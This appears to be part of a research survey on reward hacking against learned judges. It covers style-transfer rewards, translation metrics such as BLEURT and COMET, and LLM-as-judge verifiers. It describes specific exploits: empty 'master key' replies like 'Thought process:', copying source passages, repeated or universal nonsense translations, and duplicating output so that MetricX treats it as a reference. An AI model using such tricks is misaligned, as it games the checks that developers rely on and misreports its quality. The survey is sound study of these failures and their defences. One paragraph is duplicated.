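The trained policies scored far above every untrained model. Of the four baselines, GPT-oss-120B scored highest for every author, with 0.370 for Dickens. The table shows the average style score on test prompts, first without and then with example passages in the prompt.

| Target | Trained policy | GPT-oss-120B | Trained policy, with examples | GPT-oss-120B, with examples |
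|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 | 0.971 | 0.548 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 | 0.948 | 0.731 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 | 0.809 | 0.551 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 | 0.798 | 0.413 |

These scores are rescaled similarities, not percentages. A score of 0 is the 25th percentile of different-author pairs, a score of 1 is the 75th percentile of genuine same-author pairs, and anything outside that range becomes 0 or 1. A score of 0.984 means that the judge scores the average story as almost as close to a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* as the better-matched pairs of passages by one real author are to each other.

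The average genuine pair would score about 0.74 on this scale by the 1,500-word figures, or about 0.83 by a rough calculation from the main table. The Austen and Twain policies score above both, and the other two score close to them. These scores are not suspicious in themselves, because genuine pairs come from two different books, and a story that imitates one particular book could reasonably be closer to it.

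The cut-off at 1 applies only to the published scores. In training, the policy kept earning more as similarity rose above the 75th percentile, up to a perfect similarity of 1, which a word-for-word copy of the passage would reach. The Austen stories average 0.984 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so many must be at or near the cut-off, and the published scores cannot show how far beyond it they went.

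The same judge filtered the demonstrations, supplied most of the reward and produced the final scores. The results show that the policies learned to score highly with this judge on new plots, but not whether a reader of Austen would agree with its scores. The paper reports no human ratings of the stories and no second style judge. Scores from the training judge may have risen much more than scores from a separate panel would have, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

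The comparison with untrained models has a similar limit, because none of them had trained against the judge. The results table also omits the policy after the demonstrations but before GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward.

In their one check on the judge, Liu and colleagues kept *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess* out of its training data. It still gave high scores for those two targets, so the scores are unlikely to depend on the judge having memorised the books. But a judge that generalises to an unfamiliar novel can still accept a bad imitation of it.

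Liu and colleagues caution that the judge started out as a model for matching meaning, so its score may still partly reflect shared words and subject matter. They also note that training on only 50 plots can encourage structures that repeatedly earn a high reward, such as similar openings, but the paper does not say how often this happened. They suggest that Hardy and Dickens score lower because the policy tends to smooth out dialect, archaic words and Dickens's French phrases. Alternatively, the judge may rely on cues that are easier to reproduce for Austen and Twain. Scores from a single judge cannot distinguish between these explanations.

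### A style reward with separate scorers

*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used a learned style judge as a reward, but measured the results with other scorers too. The task was to rewrite short texts in the style of a new author without changing the meaning. The researchers first trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of ten authors. For each new target author, GRPO then learned how strongly to apply four of these adapters in each of the model's 32 layers. GRPO therefore adjusted only 128 numbers per target author, so the policy had far less freedom than one whose weights can all change.

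Their style score measures movement towards the target author:

style = max(sim(output, target) − sim(source, target), 0) / (1 − sim(source, target))

If the source text has a similarity of 0.60 to the target author's texts and the rewritten version has 0.66, the score is 0.06 / 0.40, or 0.15. The reward is the square root of this score times a meaning score, so a zero in either gives no reward. An embedding model called STAR computes the similarities, and the meaning score estimates whether the source and the rewritten text imply each other.

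For the held-out style scorer, Thillainathan and colleagues trained a new embedding model on Gutenberg texts. They matched topics more finely than Liu and colleagues did, using an automatic method to sort the passages into 50 topic clusters. They drew same-author pairs from different clusters and different-author pairs from the same cluster, so judging authorship by topic would give the wrong answer.

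A purpose-built model was necessary because the widely used style models LUAR and StyleDistance scored a same-author pair of literary test passages above a different-author pair only 58% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The new scorer did so 72% of the time and STAR 71%, so even these two are weak on short passages. Both are also built on the language model RoBERTa, in different sizes, and may share some of its errors.

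The table compares several systems on 100 pairs of source and target authors. ASTRAPOP is an earlier style-transfer system that Thillainathan and colleagues retrained with the AuthorMix reward, and STYLL prompts a language model with descriptions and examples of the target style. Held-out meaning is the similarity of sentence embeddings.

| System | Style, rewarded scorer | Style, held-out scorer | Meaning, rewarded scorer | Meaning, held-out scorer |
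|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| STYLL | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| ASTRAPOP before GRPO | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ASTRAPOP after 300 steps of GRPO | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

AuthorMix does well on both pairs of scorers, which is better evidence than Liu and colleagues could offer. But its style score of 0.35 should be compared with the 0.21 that the held-out scorer gives a neutral paraphrase, which makes no attempt at the target style. One likely cause of that 0.21 is that the formula scores any movement away from the target as zero, so random movement in both directions still has a positive average.

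After 300 steps of retraining, ASTRAPOP had the highest score of any system on the style scorer used in its reward, but its held-out style score had not changed and meaning had become worse on both scorers. The rewarded style score rose by only 0.02, which is too little to prove exploitation, but anyone choosing a system by that score alone would have picked this version.

The meaning scorers also make mistakes. In one example from *AuthorMix*, the source text has a speaker who wants to tell the listeners something. TinyStyler, another style-transfer model, produced a sentence that repeats "and tell you all" four times. This sentence scored 0.80 for meaning, while a fluent version by GPT-5.1 scored 0.77. TinyStyler had not trained against this scorer, so the false positive existed before any policy was rewarded for exploiting it.

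### Rewarding only style or only meaning

Thillainathan and colleagues tested whether both halves of the reward were necessary by training versions with only one of them. The test was small, with two target authors (Arthur Conan Doyle and Edith Wharton) and 20 source-target pairs.

| Reward | Style, rewarded scorer | Style, held-out scorer | Meaning, rewarded scorer | Meaning, held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
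| Meaning only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Style only | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

When the reward measured only whether the meaning was preserved, the policy learned to return the source almost unchanged. The judge correctly scored these copies as preserving the meaning, so the problem was an incomplete reward.

The style-only result is harder to interpret. This version scored lower on the rewarded style scorer than the version trained on both rewards, and the two scored equally on the held-out scorer. Thillainathan and colleagues suggest that without the meaning score to anchor it, the policy drifted into degenerate rewrites that also hurt style. That may have happened, but such rewrites do not maximise the style reward. Both versions search the same possible settings of 128 numbers, so a perfect search on style alone would have at least matched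 the combined version's 0.15. The meaning-only version also fell short of the combined version on its own rewarded scorer, 0.82 to 0.85. Both shortfalls look like failures of the search, or noise in a small sample. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a policy behaves when it trains hard against a style judge.

### What human readers could tell

Thillainathan and colleagues also had people judge the outputs of five systems on 50 source sentences. Three raters per output read five texts by the source author and five by the target author, then chose which set the output resembled more. They chose the target author for 63% of the outputs from each of AuthorMix and STYLL, but for only 40% of those from GPT-5.1, below the 50% expected from guessing.

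The raters had STYLL and AuthorMix tied. The held-out scorer also rated the two about equally, but the scorer used in the reward gave STYLL less than half of AuthorMix's score. The held-out scorer disagreed with the raters on TinyStyler, however. It gave TinyStyler only 0.26, while the raters put it at 61%, close to the leaders.

On individual outputs, the rewarded style score had almost no correlation with the human choices (0.10), whereas the meaning score had a moderate correlation with human ratings of meaning (0.47). The low style correlation is partly due to the raters, who agreed on style only 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. With ratings this noisy, even a perfect style judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.5, by a rough estimate, but 0.10 is still well below that. Untrained readers are therefore a weak check on a style judge, and Liu and colleagues could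 not have settled whether the stories sound like Austen by asking a few people.

### Borrowed wording

Copying the target author's words is perhaps the easiest way to fool a style judge. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) asked language models to rewrite a text in the style of a sample. They compared simple prompting with their own method, which changes the model's internal activations during generation. The table shows results for Reddit posts with the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Wording overlap is the ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

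| | Simple prompt | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Style similarity, LUAR | 0.849 | 0.656 |
| Style similarity, StyleCAV | 0.833 | 0.676 |
| Style similarity, StyleDistance | 0.937 | 0.872 |
| Wording overlap with the style sample | 0.591 | 0.039 |
| Similarity of meaning to the source | 0.293 | 0.681 |
| Length relative to the source | 23.45 | 0.88 |

All three style models scored the simple prompt highest, though its outputs mostly dropped the source text and repeated the sample. Tran and colleagues grey out these results because they reflect copying. The pattern was the same with this model on tweets and longer texts. It was weaker with a second model, Qwen3-4B, and on tweets only LUAR still scored the simple prompt highest.

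A paragraph copied from *Emma* is in Austen's style by definition. It fails only because the task was to write something new, which a style score doesn't measure. A held-out style judge might not help, since three separately trained models made the same mistake here. The overlap measure, which compares words, revealed the copying.

Length and shared training can distort style scores too. TinyStyler's Reddit outputs were more than four times as long as their sources, which gives a style model more material to match. TinyStyler also uses embeddings trained with the same kind of objective as StyleCAV. StyleCAV rated TinyStyler above the steered Qwen3-4B, 0.788 to 0.678, but human annotators preferred the steered outputs in 114 of 185 non-tied comparisons. The annotators may have been responding to fluency or meaning as much as to style.

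None of these systems was trained against the three style models, so the results show what the models accept, but not what a policy would learn from them. Liu and colleagues' reward gives an idea of the incentive. A story that copies its reference passage word for word and adds "THE END" has a similarity of about 1, which contributes 0.6 to the reward. If the writing earns full marks but the content judge halves them because the story ignores the plot, content adds about 0.12, and completeness adds 0.1. The total is 0.82. A flawlessly written story that follows the right plot, and whose similarity equals the average for genuine pairs of that length, earns about 0.77.

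A policy could do this only with the passage in its prompt or in memory, and all four novels are old, famous and freely available online. Borrowing a few phrases would be easier and would move the score in the same direction. When Liu and colleagues made the demonstrations, they guarded against this by telling GPT-oss-120B not to reuse more than five consecutive words from the style sample. The GRPO reward has no such rule, though it sets a low cap on the content score for stories that mention the author or title. The paper does not report how much wording the finished stories share with the four books.

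## Machine translation: one sentence that scored well against any reference

A translation, unlike an author's style, has to fit one source sentence, so an output that scores well for hundreds of sources is a false positive for nearly all of them. Translation also has many competing metrics, so researchers can train on one and monitor scores on the others. Yan and colleagues did this with six metrics, using each in turn as the reward.

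### What the metrics compare

| Metric | Texts it compares | How it produces a score | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Translation, reference | Counts shared word sequences | None |
| BERTScore | Translation, reference | Matches words by their embeddings | BERT or RoBERTa |
| BARTScore | Translation and either reference or source | Probability of generating one text from the other | BART |
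| BLEURT | Translation, reference | Predicts a human rating | BERT |
| COMET | Source, translation, reference | Predicts a human rating | XLM-RoBERTa |
| UniTE | Translation, reference, optionally source | Predicts a human rating | XLM-RoBERTa |

BLEU often gives a good paraphrase a low score, but it gives a hotel review a score near zero when the reference is about something else. *The Inside Story* (2023) explains that COMET embeds the source, translation and reference separately and combines the embeddings into a score, while UniTE processes the three texts together. COMET is trained to minimise the squared difference between its scores and human ratings, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

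COMET takes the source as input, but its score depends mostly on the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports that replacing the source with an unrelated one lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered it to 0.45. In the second case, the translation still fitted its source.

### Minimum risk training

Yan and colleagues first trained translation models in the conventional way, on 4.3 million sentence pairs for English and German. They then continued with minimum risk training, a method older than GRPO. For each source sentence x, the model proposes 12 candidate translations. The metric scores each candidate y, and a high score means a low loss Δ. Training reduces the expected loss, or risk:

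risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, reference)

Suppose there are only three candidates and the loss is 1 minus the score. A good translation has a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.70, a mediocre one has 0.4 and scores 0.60, and a hotel review has 0.1 and scores 0.87. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.13, or 0.323. Gradient descent raises each candidate's logit in proportion to its probability times the gap between the expected loss and its own loss. That gives 0.5 × 0.023 = 0.012 for the good translation and 0.1 × 0.193 = 0.019 for the review. The review's logit rises more, even though the review starts out one-fifth as likely.

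GRPO's comparison with the group average is similar, but GRPO samples outputs at random. Yan and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, so a false positive could enter training only if the model already gave it a fairly high probability. The risk formula also contains no KL penalty.

### Where BLEURT and BARTScore failed

On the English–German test set of 3,003 sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced one hotel review 689 times and the same review with one letter capitalised differently 386 times. Together they make up more than a third of its output. The text praises the hotel's location and staff in clumsy German and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT gave it 0.897 when the reference was the single letter "a", 0.869 for "123" and 0.834 for a sentence wishing someone sunshine.

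The other metrics exposed the failure. The table shows how BLEURT, BLEU and COMET changed when BLEURT was the reward, measured where BLEURT peaked.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
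| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

A COMET score can fall by more than 100% because it can go below zero. A 435% fall would take a score of 0.50 to about −1.7.

BLEURT rose most in the two directions where the translations became useless. For Finnish the collapse was partial, with BLEU halving while BLEURT barely moved. Training on translation into English caused no collapse, but these runs peaked within 550 steps and had less time to move away from their starting point.

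BARTScore did worse, collapsing in every direction except Finnish to English. From German to English, BARTScore improved by 39% while BLEU fell by 99.7%. The two most frequent outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, consisted of the word "Mallorca!" repeated.

### Metrics that did not collapse

Training on BLEU or BERTScore changed little. BLEU had already selected the starting model, so there was almost nothing left to gain.

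Training on COMET or UniTE produced larger changes without a collapse. In English-to-German translation, training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and the UniTE score by about 10%, but lowered BLEU by 15%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model learned to convey the right meaning in different words from the reference. That is plausible for COMET but less convincing for the version of UniTE that also uses the source, since training on it lowered BLEU by 39%, BERTScore by 15% and even COMET by 4%. The comparison relies on automatic metrics, so it cannot distinguish free translation from mild exploitation.

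### Two proposed causes

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT tolerates the reviews because its own training data comes partly from translation corpora, with many machine-made examples added. In the earlier formula for the optimum, the false positive had a high starting probability from the translation data and a high reward from BLEURT.

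Hotel reviews explain at most part of the collapse, because training from German to English used the same sentence pairs in reverse and BLEURT caused no collapse there. BLEURT does not take the source sentence as input, so part of the cause is probably that it scores German less reliably than English. Yan and colleagues did not repeat the training without the reviews, which would have tested the hotel-review explanation directly.

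The other cause that Yan and colleagues propose is the metric's design. BARTScore relies on the probability that a language model generates a text, and that probability is high for repeated simple words. In a further experiment, they rewarded only the probability of the reference given the translation. The translation model then found universal suffixes, strings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

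### Adding word-level information

One remedy adds the conventional training loss, which raises the probability of each word in the reference:

loss = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × negative log-likelihood of the reference

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT from English to German no longer collapsed. BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable, and the metrics that predict human ratings rose. Unlike a KL penalty, this extra term steers the policy towards the target, because it favours the reference's own words. However, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE improved less than they had early in training on BLEURT alone, before the collapse, although BLEU and BERTScore were already falling by then.

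The other remedy combines two metrics in the reward, so that a false positive has to score well on both. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET worked. The combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, but COMET was part of that reward and UniTE is closely related to COMET. BLEU and BERTScore scores stayed stable, which is better evidence that the remedy worked.

Yan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is high when the outputs are spread over many different sentences. For 3,003 outputs, the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The human references and the models trained on either combination reached this maximum. The model trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58, as if it had produced only about 96 different sentences, all equally often. Entropy detects only repetition, though, so 3,003 different wrong translations would also score 11.55.

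### Metrics that move together

Metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to rise and fall together in these experiments. BERTScore and BLEURT, both based on BERT, were more strongly correlated than most pairs, as were COMET and UniTE, both based on XLM-RoBERTa. The correlation between BERTScore and BLEURT was 0.82 even for translation out of English, where BLEURT failed.

A related metric can still reveal a severe failure. BERTScore fell by 107% in the English–German collapse, even though it shares a base with BLEURT. Agreement between related metrics is much weaker evidence, because both may have the same flaw.

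Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found a similar problem outside reinforcement learning. Using a metric to filter training data or to choose between candidate translations distorted the scores of individual translations, even on related metrics that the systems had not used. A held-out judge should therefore not be closely related to the rewarded one. BLEU is crude but useful here because it has no learned parts.

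### A universal translation for COMET

Before Yan and colleagues' experiments, *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, 2020) had already reported that a single sentence submitted for every item in a test set can score surprisingly high. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), COMET-QE, a version of COMET that uses no reference, scored a copy of the source above the genuine translation, 0.126 to 0.114. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET gives positive scores even to empty translations, much as some language-model judges accept near-empty answers.

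COMET did not collapse in Yan and colleagues' training, but a later version also has a universal translation. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai found it by direct search instead of training a policy (*Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, 2025). They first optimised an embedding to score well with many sources and references at once. A second model turned this embedding into text, and a search then replaced one token at a time with whichever of COMET's 250,000 tokens raised the average score most. For English to Japanese, the search made 140 replacements and took under two hours on eight GPUs.

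The result is a jumble of Japanese, a Czech word and stray symbols. The table compares the best such text for each language with real translations by M2M100, a small multilingual model. ChrF measures character overlap.

| | COMET, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| One fixed text | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

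The text also works on test sentences that were not used in the search. The German margin is small, and M2M100 is far from the best translator available.

A metric can therefore have a universal false positive even if training against it does not collapse. The readable sentence from before the token search scored only 61.3 for Japanese, and a policy would almost never produce the final jumble by chance. Beam search over likely translations is even less likely to find it. Training against COMET may have avoided collapse largely because the metric's worst errors were hard to find.

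### Training on learned metrics since 2025

Translation researchers now use learned metrics as rewards for large language models. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET with a reference and warns that COMET's continuous score may make training unstable. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) uses BLEU, COMETKiwi (a reference-free metric), or their sum.

Ye, Fu and colleagues report in *Translation with Thought* (2026) that training with GRPO on COMET or COMETKiwi alone kept those scores high while BLEU fell rapidly. The model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. The metrics rose together when BLEU was added to the COMET reward. The caption to the training curves is not entirely consistent with this, since it describes quality as improving under every reward. The paper's main quality score averages BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi, two of which are also in the final reward.

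A judge that is almost perfect on its initial data can also fail. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's subtitle translations above those of the policy's starting model, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. When they froze it and trained the policy with GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the policy began to translate lines that did not exist in the source. The quality gap between the policy's translations and GPT-4o's, as rated by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge of its own translations, but the invented lines are clear errors. The researchers addressed this by retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs and having it predict BLEU as well, because retraining on preferences alone was unstable.

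*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe recent collapse. Many of the languages studied had few reference translations, so the researchers rewarded the policy with MetricX, a learned metric that can compare a translation directly with its source. MetricX does not check which language the translation is in. After GRPO training with MetricX as the only reward, 92% of outputs were in the wrong language.

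Liu, Ouyang and colleagues then added a language check, which gives the worst possible score to any output in the wrong language. Their full method also rewards word alignment, or how well words in the source and translation correspond. The last two columns below show average scores for translation into and out of seven languages. SpBLEU is a multilingual form of BLEU, and the xCOMET scores include a penalty for output in the wrong language.

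| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (reference: 62 tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The version with only the language check had the highest xCOMET score but a lower spBLEU than the untrained model. Although xCOMET was not in the reward, anyone who judged the versions by it alone would have chosen this one over the full method. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added content, but the untrained model's outputs were even longer.

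Human annotators also compared translations from the model trained with the full method with those from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% of cases from English to Kannada, with 39% ties. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than any of the metric scores, but it covers only two language directions.

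In a preliminary run with a much smaller model, the policy exploited the format of MetricX's input. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it receives all its texts joined into one. The policy learned to write its translation twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched. The small model did this in 100% of cases, but the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

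One old weakness, high scores for copied source text, did not appear in a recent version of COMETKiwi. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the metric gave copied source text an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

The same competition shows that a combination of metrics can still mislead. For most language pairs, its automatic ranking combined five scores, all from learned metrics or language-model judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one pair, but human evaluators placed it considerably lower. Some entrants had used one of the ranking's judging methods as a reward model. That does not prove that Shy-hunyuan-MT exploited the metrics, since automatic and human rankings can differ for other reasons. But except for two language pairs with little data, the ranking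 included no word-overlap measure like the one that exposed BLEURT's hotel review.

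## Answers compared with a reference: empty replies, copying and padding

Even when a judge compares answers with a reference, policies have earned high scores with replies that contain no answer, with text copied from their source material, and with padding. This comparison should be easier than comparing two translations, because a reference answer is often just a number or a short phrase. A high score for a reply with no answer is plainly a false positive, but high scores for copied or padded text are harder to classify, because the text may really have the property that the judge measures.

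### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response. It received the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0.

The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the policy's replies as correct.

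The training included a KL penalty with β at 0.01, which was far too weak to prevent this. When a policy switches to giving one reply almost every time, the divergence is roughly the logarithm of 1 over that reply's starting probability. For a reply that starts at one in a billion, this is about 21, so the penalty is 0.21. The switch would still pay if the judge had been accepting fewer than about 69% of the policy's answers. (The run normalised its rewards, so the real exchange rate was different.)

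A reply that rare would probably never have appeared, though, because the whole run produced only about 120,000 responses, four to each question. The openers must have been much more common than that at the start, or have become so as responses got shorter.

### Ten replies without an answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Four are a blank space or a punctuation mark, three are English openers, and three are words for "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose judges included an instruction to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

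The table gives false positive rates in percent. The first three columns are for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the last two cover all ten replies and all five question sets. General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models fine-tuned to compare answers.

| Judge | ":" | "Solution" | "Thought process:" | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 89.2 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
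| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 25.4 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 0.7 | 0.2 | 37.9 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 16.9 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

When a judge supplies the reward, its highest false-positive rate across empty replies matters more than its average, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single reply that works. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, although it looks safe when tested with only a colon or the word "Solution".

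The rates also depend on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 15% of GSM8K problems and 58% of problems in MATH, a harder set. A developer who tested it only on GSM8K would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Blocking the ten known replies would not help much, because similar sentences can also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for those whose embeddings were close to the English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of the matches, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

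Agreement with human annotators, the usual measure of a judge's quality, did not reveal these failures. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the empty replies, even though its verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agreed with those of human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

### Judge size and hidden questions

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty replies, but it agreed little with human verdicts (kappa of 0.10). False positive rates were much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion.

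Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges, but the pattern may hold only for Qwen models. Llama-3-8B, which is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 77% of empty replies on average.

They tentatively suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. The two agree, so the verdict is YES. They had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this occasionally. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference. The table shows average false positive rates in percent.

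| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

The large drop in mathematics fits the explanation, but Llama-3-70B's results do not. It accepted 89% of the empty replies on AIME, where it could probably solve few of the problems, so its errors there must have some other cause. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty replies on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, after the question was removed.

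That model accepted 89% of the empty replies on AIME. It could probably solve only a small share of those problems, so its errors there must have some other cause. Qwen2.5-72B also continued to accept half of the empty replies on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, after the question was removed.

Hiding the question may also create false negatives, which this test did not measure. For example, whether "20" matches "20 km/h" depends on whether the question specified the unit. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere.

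Asking the judge to reason first was less reliable. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%.

### A judge retrained on opening sentences

Zhao and colleagues propose training judges on examples of empty replies. They began with the data used to train Multi-sub RM, which consists of 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled YES or NO. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do, and labelled it NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data to produce two judges called Master-RM.

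The 7B version accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32B version was slightly worse, at 0.8% and 5.4%. None of the ten test replies had appeared in the training data.

Much of this resistance was present without the new examples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% before any fine-tuning, and Multi-sub RM, the same model fine-tuned on the original data alone, accepted 1.1%. This drop is surprising because the labels came from the model that had rewarded "Thought Process:". The two models were given different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM used the same prompt, and the worst case was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM and 2.9% for Master-RM.

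There is little sign that rejecting more replies made the judge too strict. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-labelled answers, Master-RM-7B was right 94.5% of the time and Multi-sub RM 95.0%. On the harder version, Master-RM-7B was right 84.4% of the time and Multi-sub RM 82.5%.

These results all come from fixed replies. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against Master-RM, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge had also improved on labelled answers before a policy exploited it with "{". Master-RM learned from the openings of solutions, and most of the test replies are openings too. This leaves an obvious gap for phrases that usually come late in a solution, such as those that announce a check of the result, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

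### Newer judges

Reward hacking persists with judges from 2025 and 2026. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to take notes while they read long documents, encountered it frequently in early experiments with Qwen3-14B as the judge. *MEMENTO* now screens each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, using simple rules and a separate language model call. An answer that fails the screen also loses all its other rewards. The final evaluation used a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

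*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits several judges before training, including the recent Qwen3.6-35B, with many strings from Huang and colleagues' collection. The audit uses the same configuration as the later training, which is sensible given how much the prompt changed the rates above. The paper also shows how an empty reply reaches a judge. The judge normally receives only the final answer, which the policy should put in a box. If there is no box, the judge receives the last 1,000 characters of the response, so a bare "Thought process:" arrives unchanged. Giving zero to every response without a box would prevent this, although a policy could still put a colon in the box.

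A more accurate judge is not always a better reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compared four models that check whether medical claims follow from the evidence, and used each to reward an agent that searches for sources. A checker's usefulness depended on the spread of its outputs during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. With a strong checker as the reward, the agent drifted towards very short answers and avoided searching.

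### Copying the retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first finds passages that bear on a question, and a language model then answers from them. Developers often evaluate the answers without a reference answer and compare them with the passages instead. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judge of this kind, has a language model split the answer into claims and check each one:

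faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

A word-for-word copy of a passage gets a perfect score by this formula, whether or not it answers the question.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models for this task with GRPO and a related method, GDPO. The rewards were simple word-overlap measures that stood in for what the learned judges score. The models learned to copy from the passages, and the learned judges scored these copies too highly. A model can therefore learn to exploit a judge's false positives even when the judge isn't part of the reward, as long as the reward favours the same kind of output.

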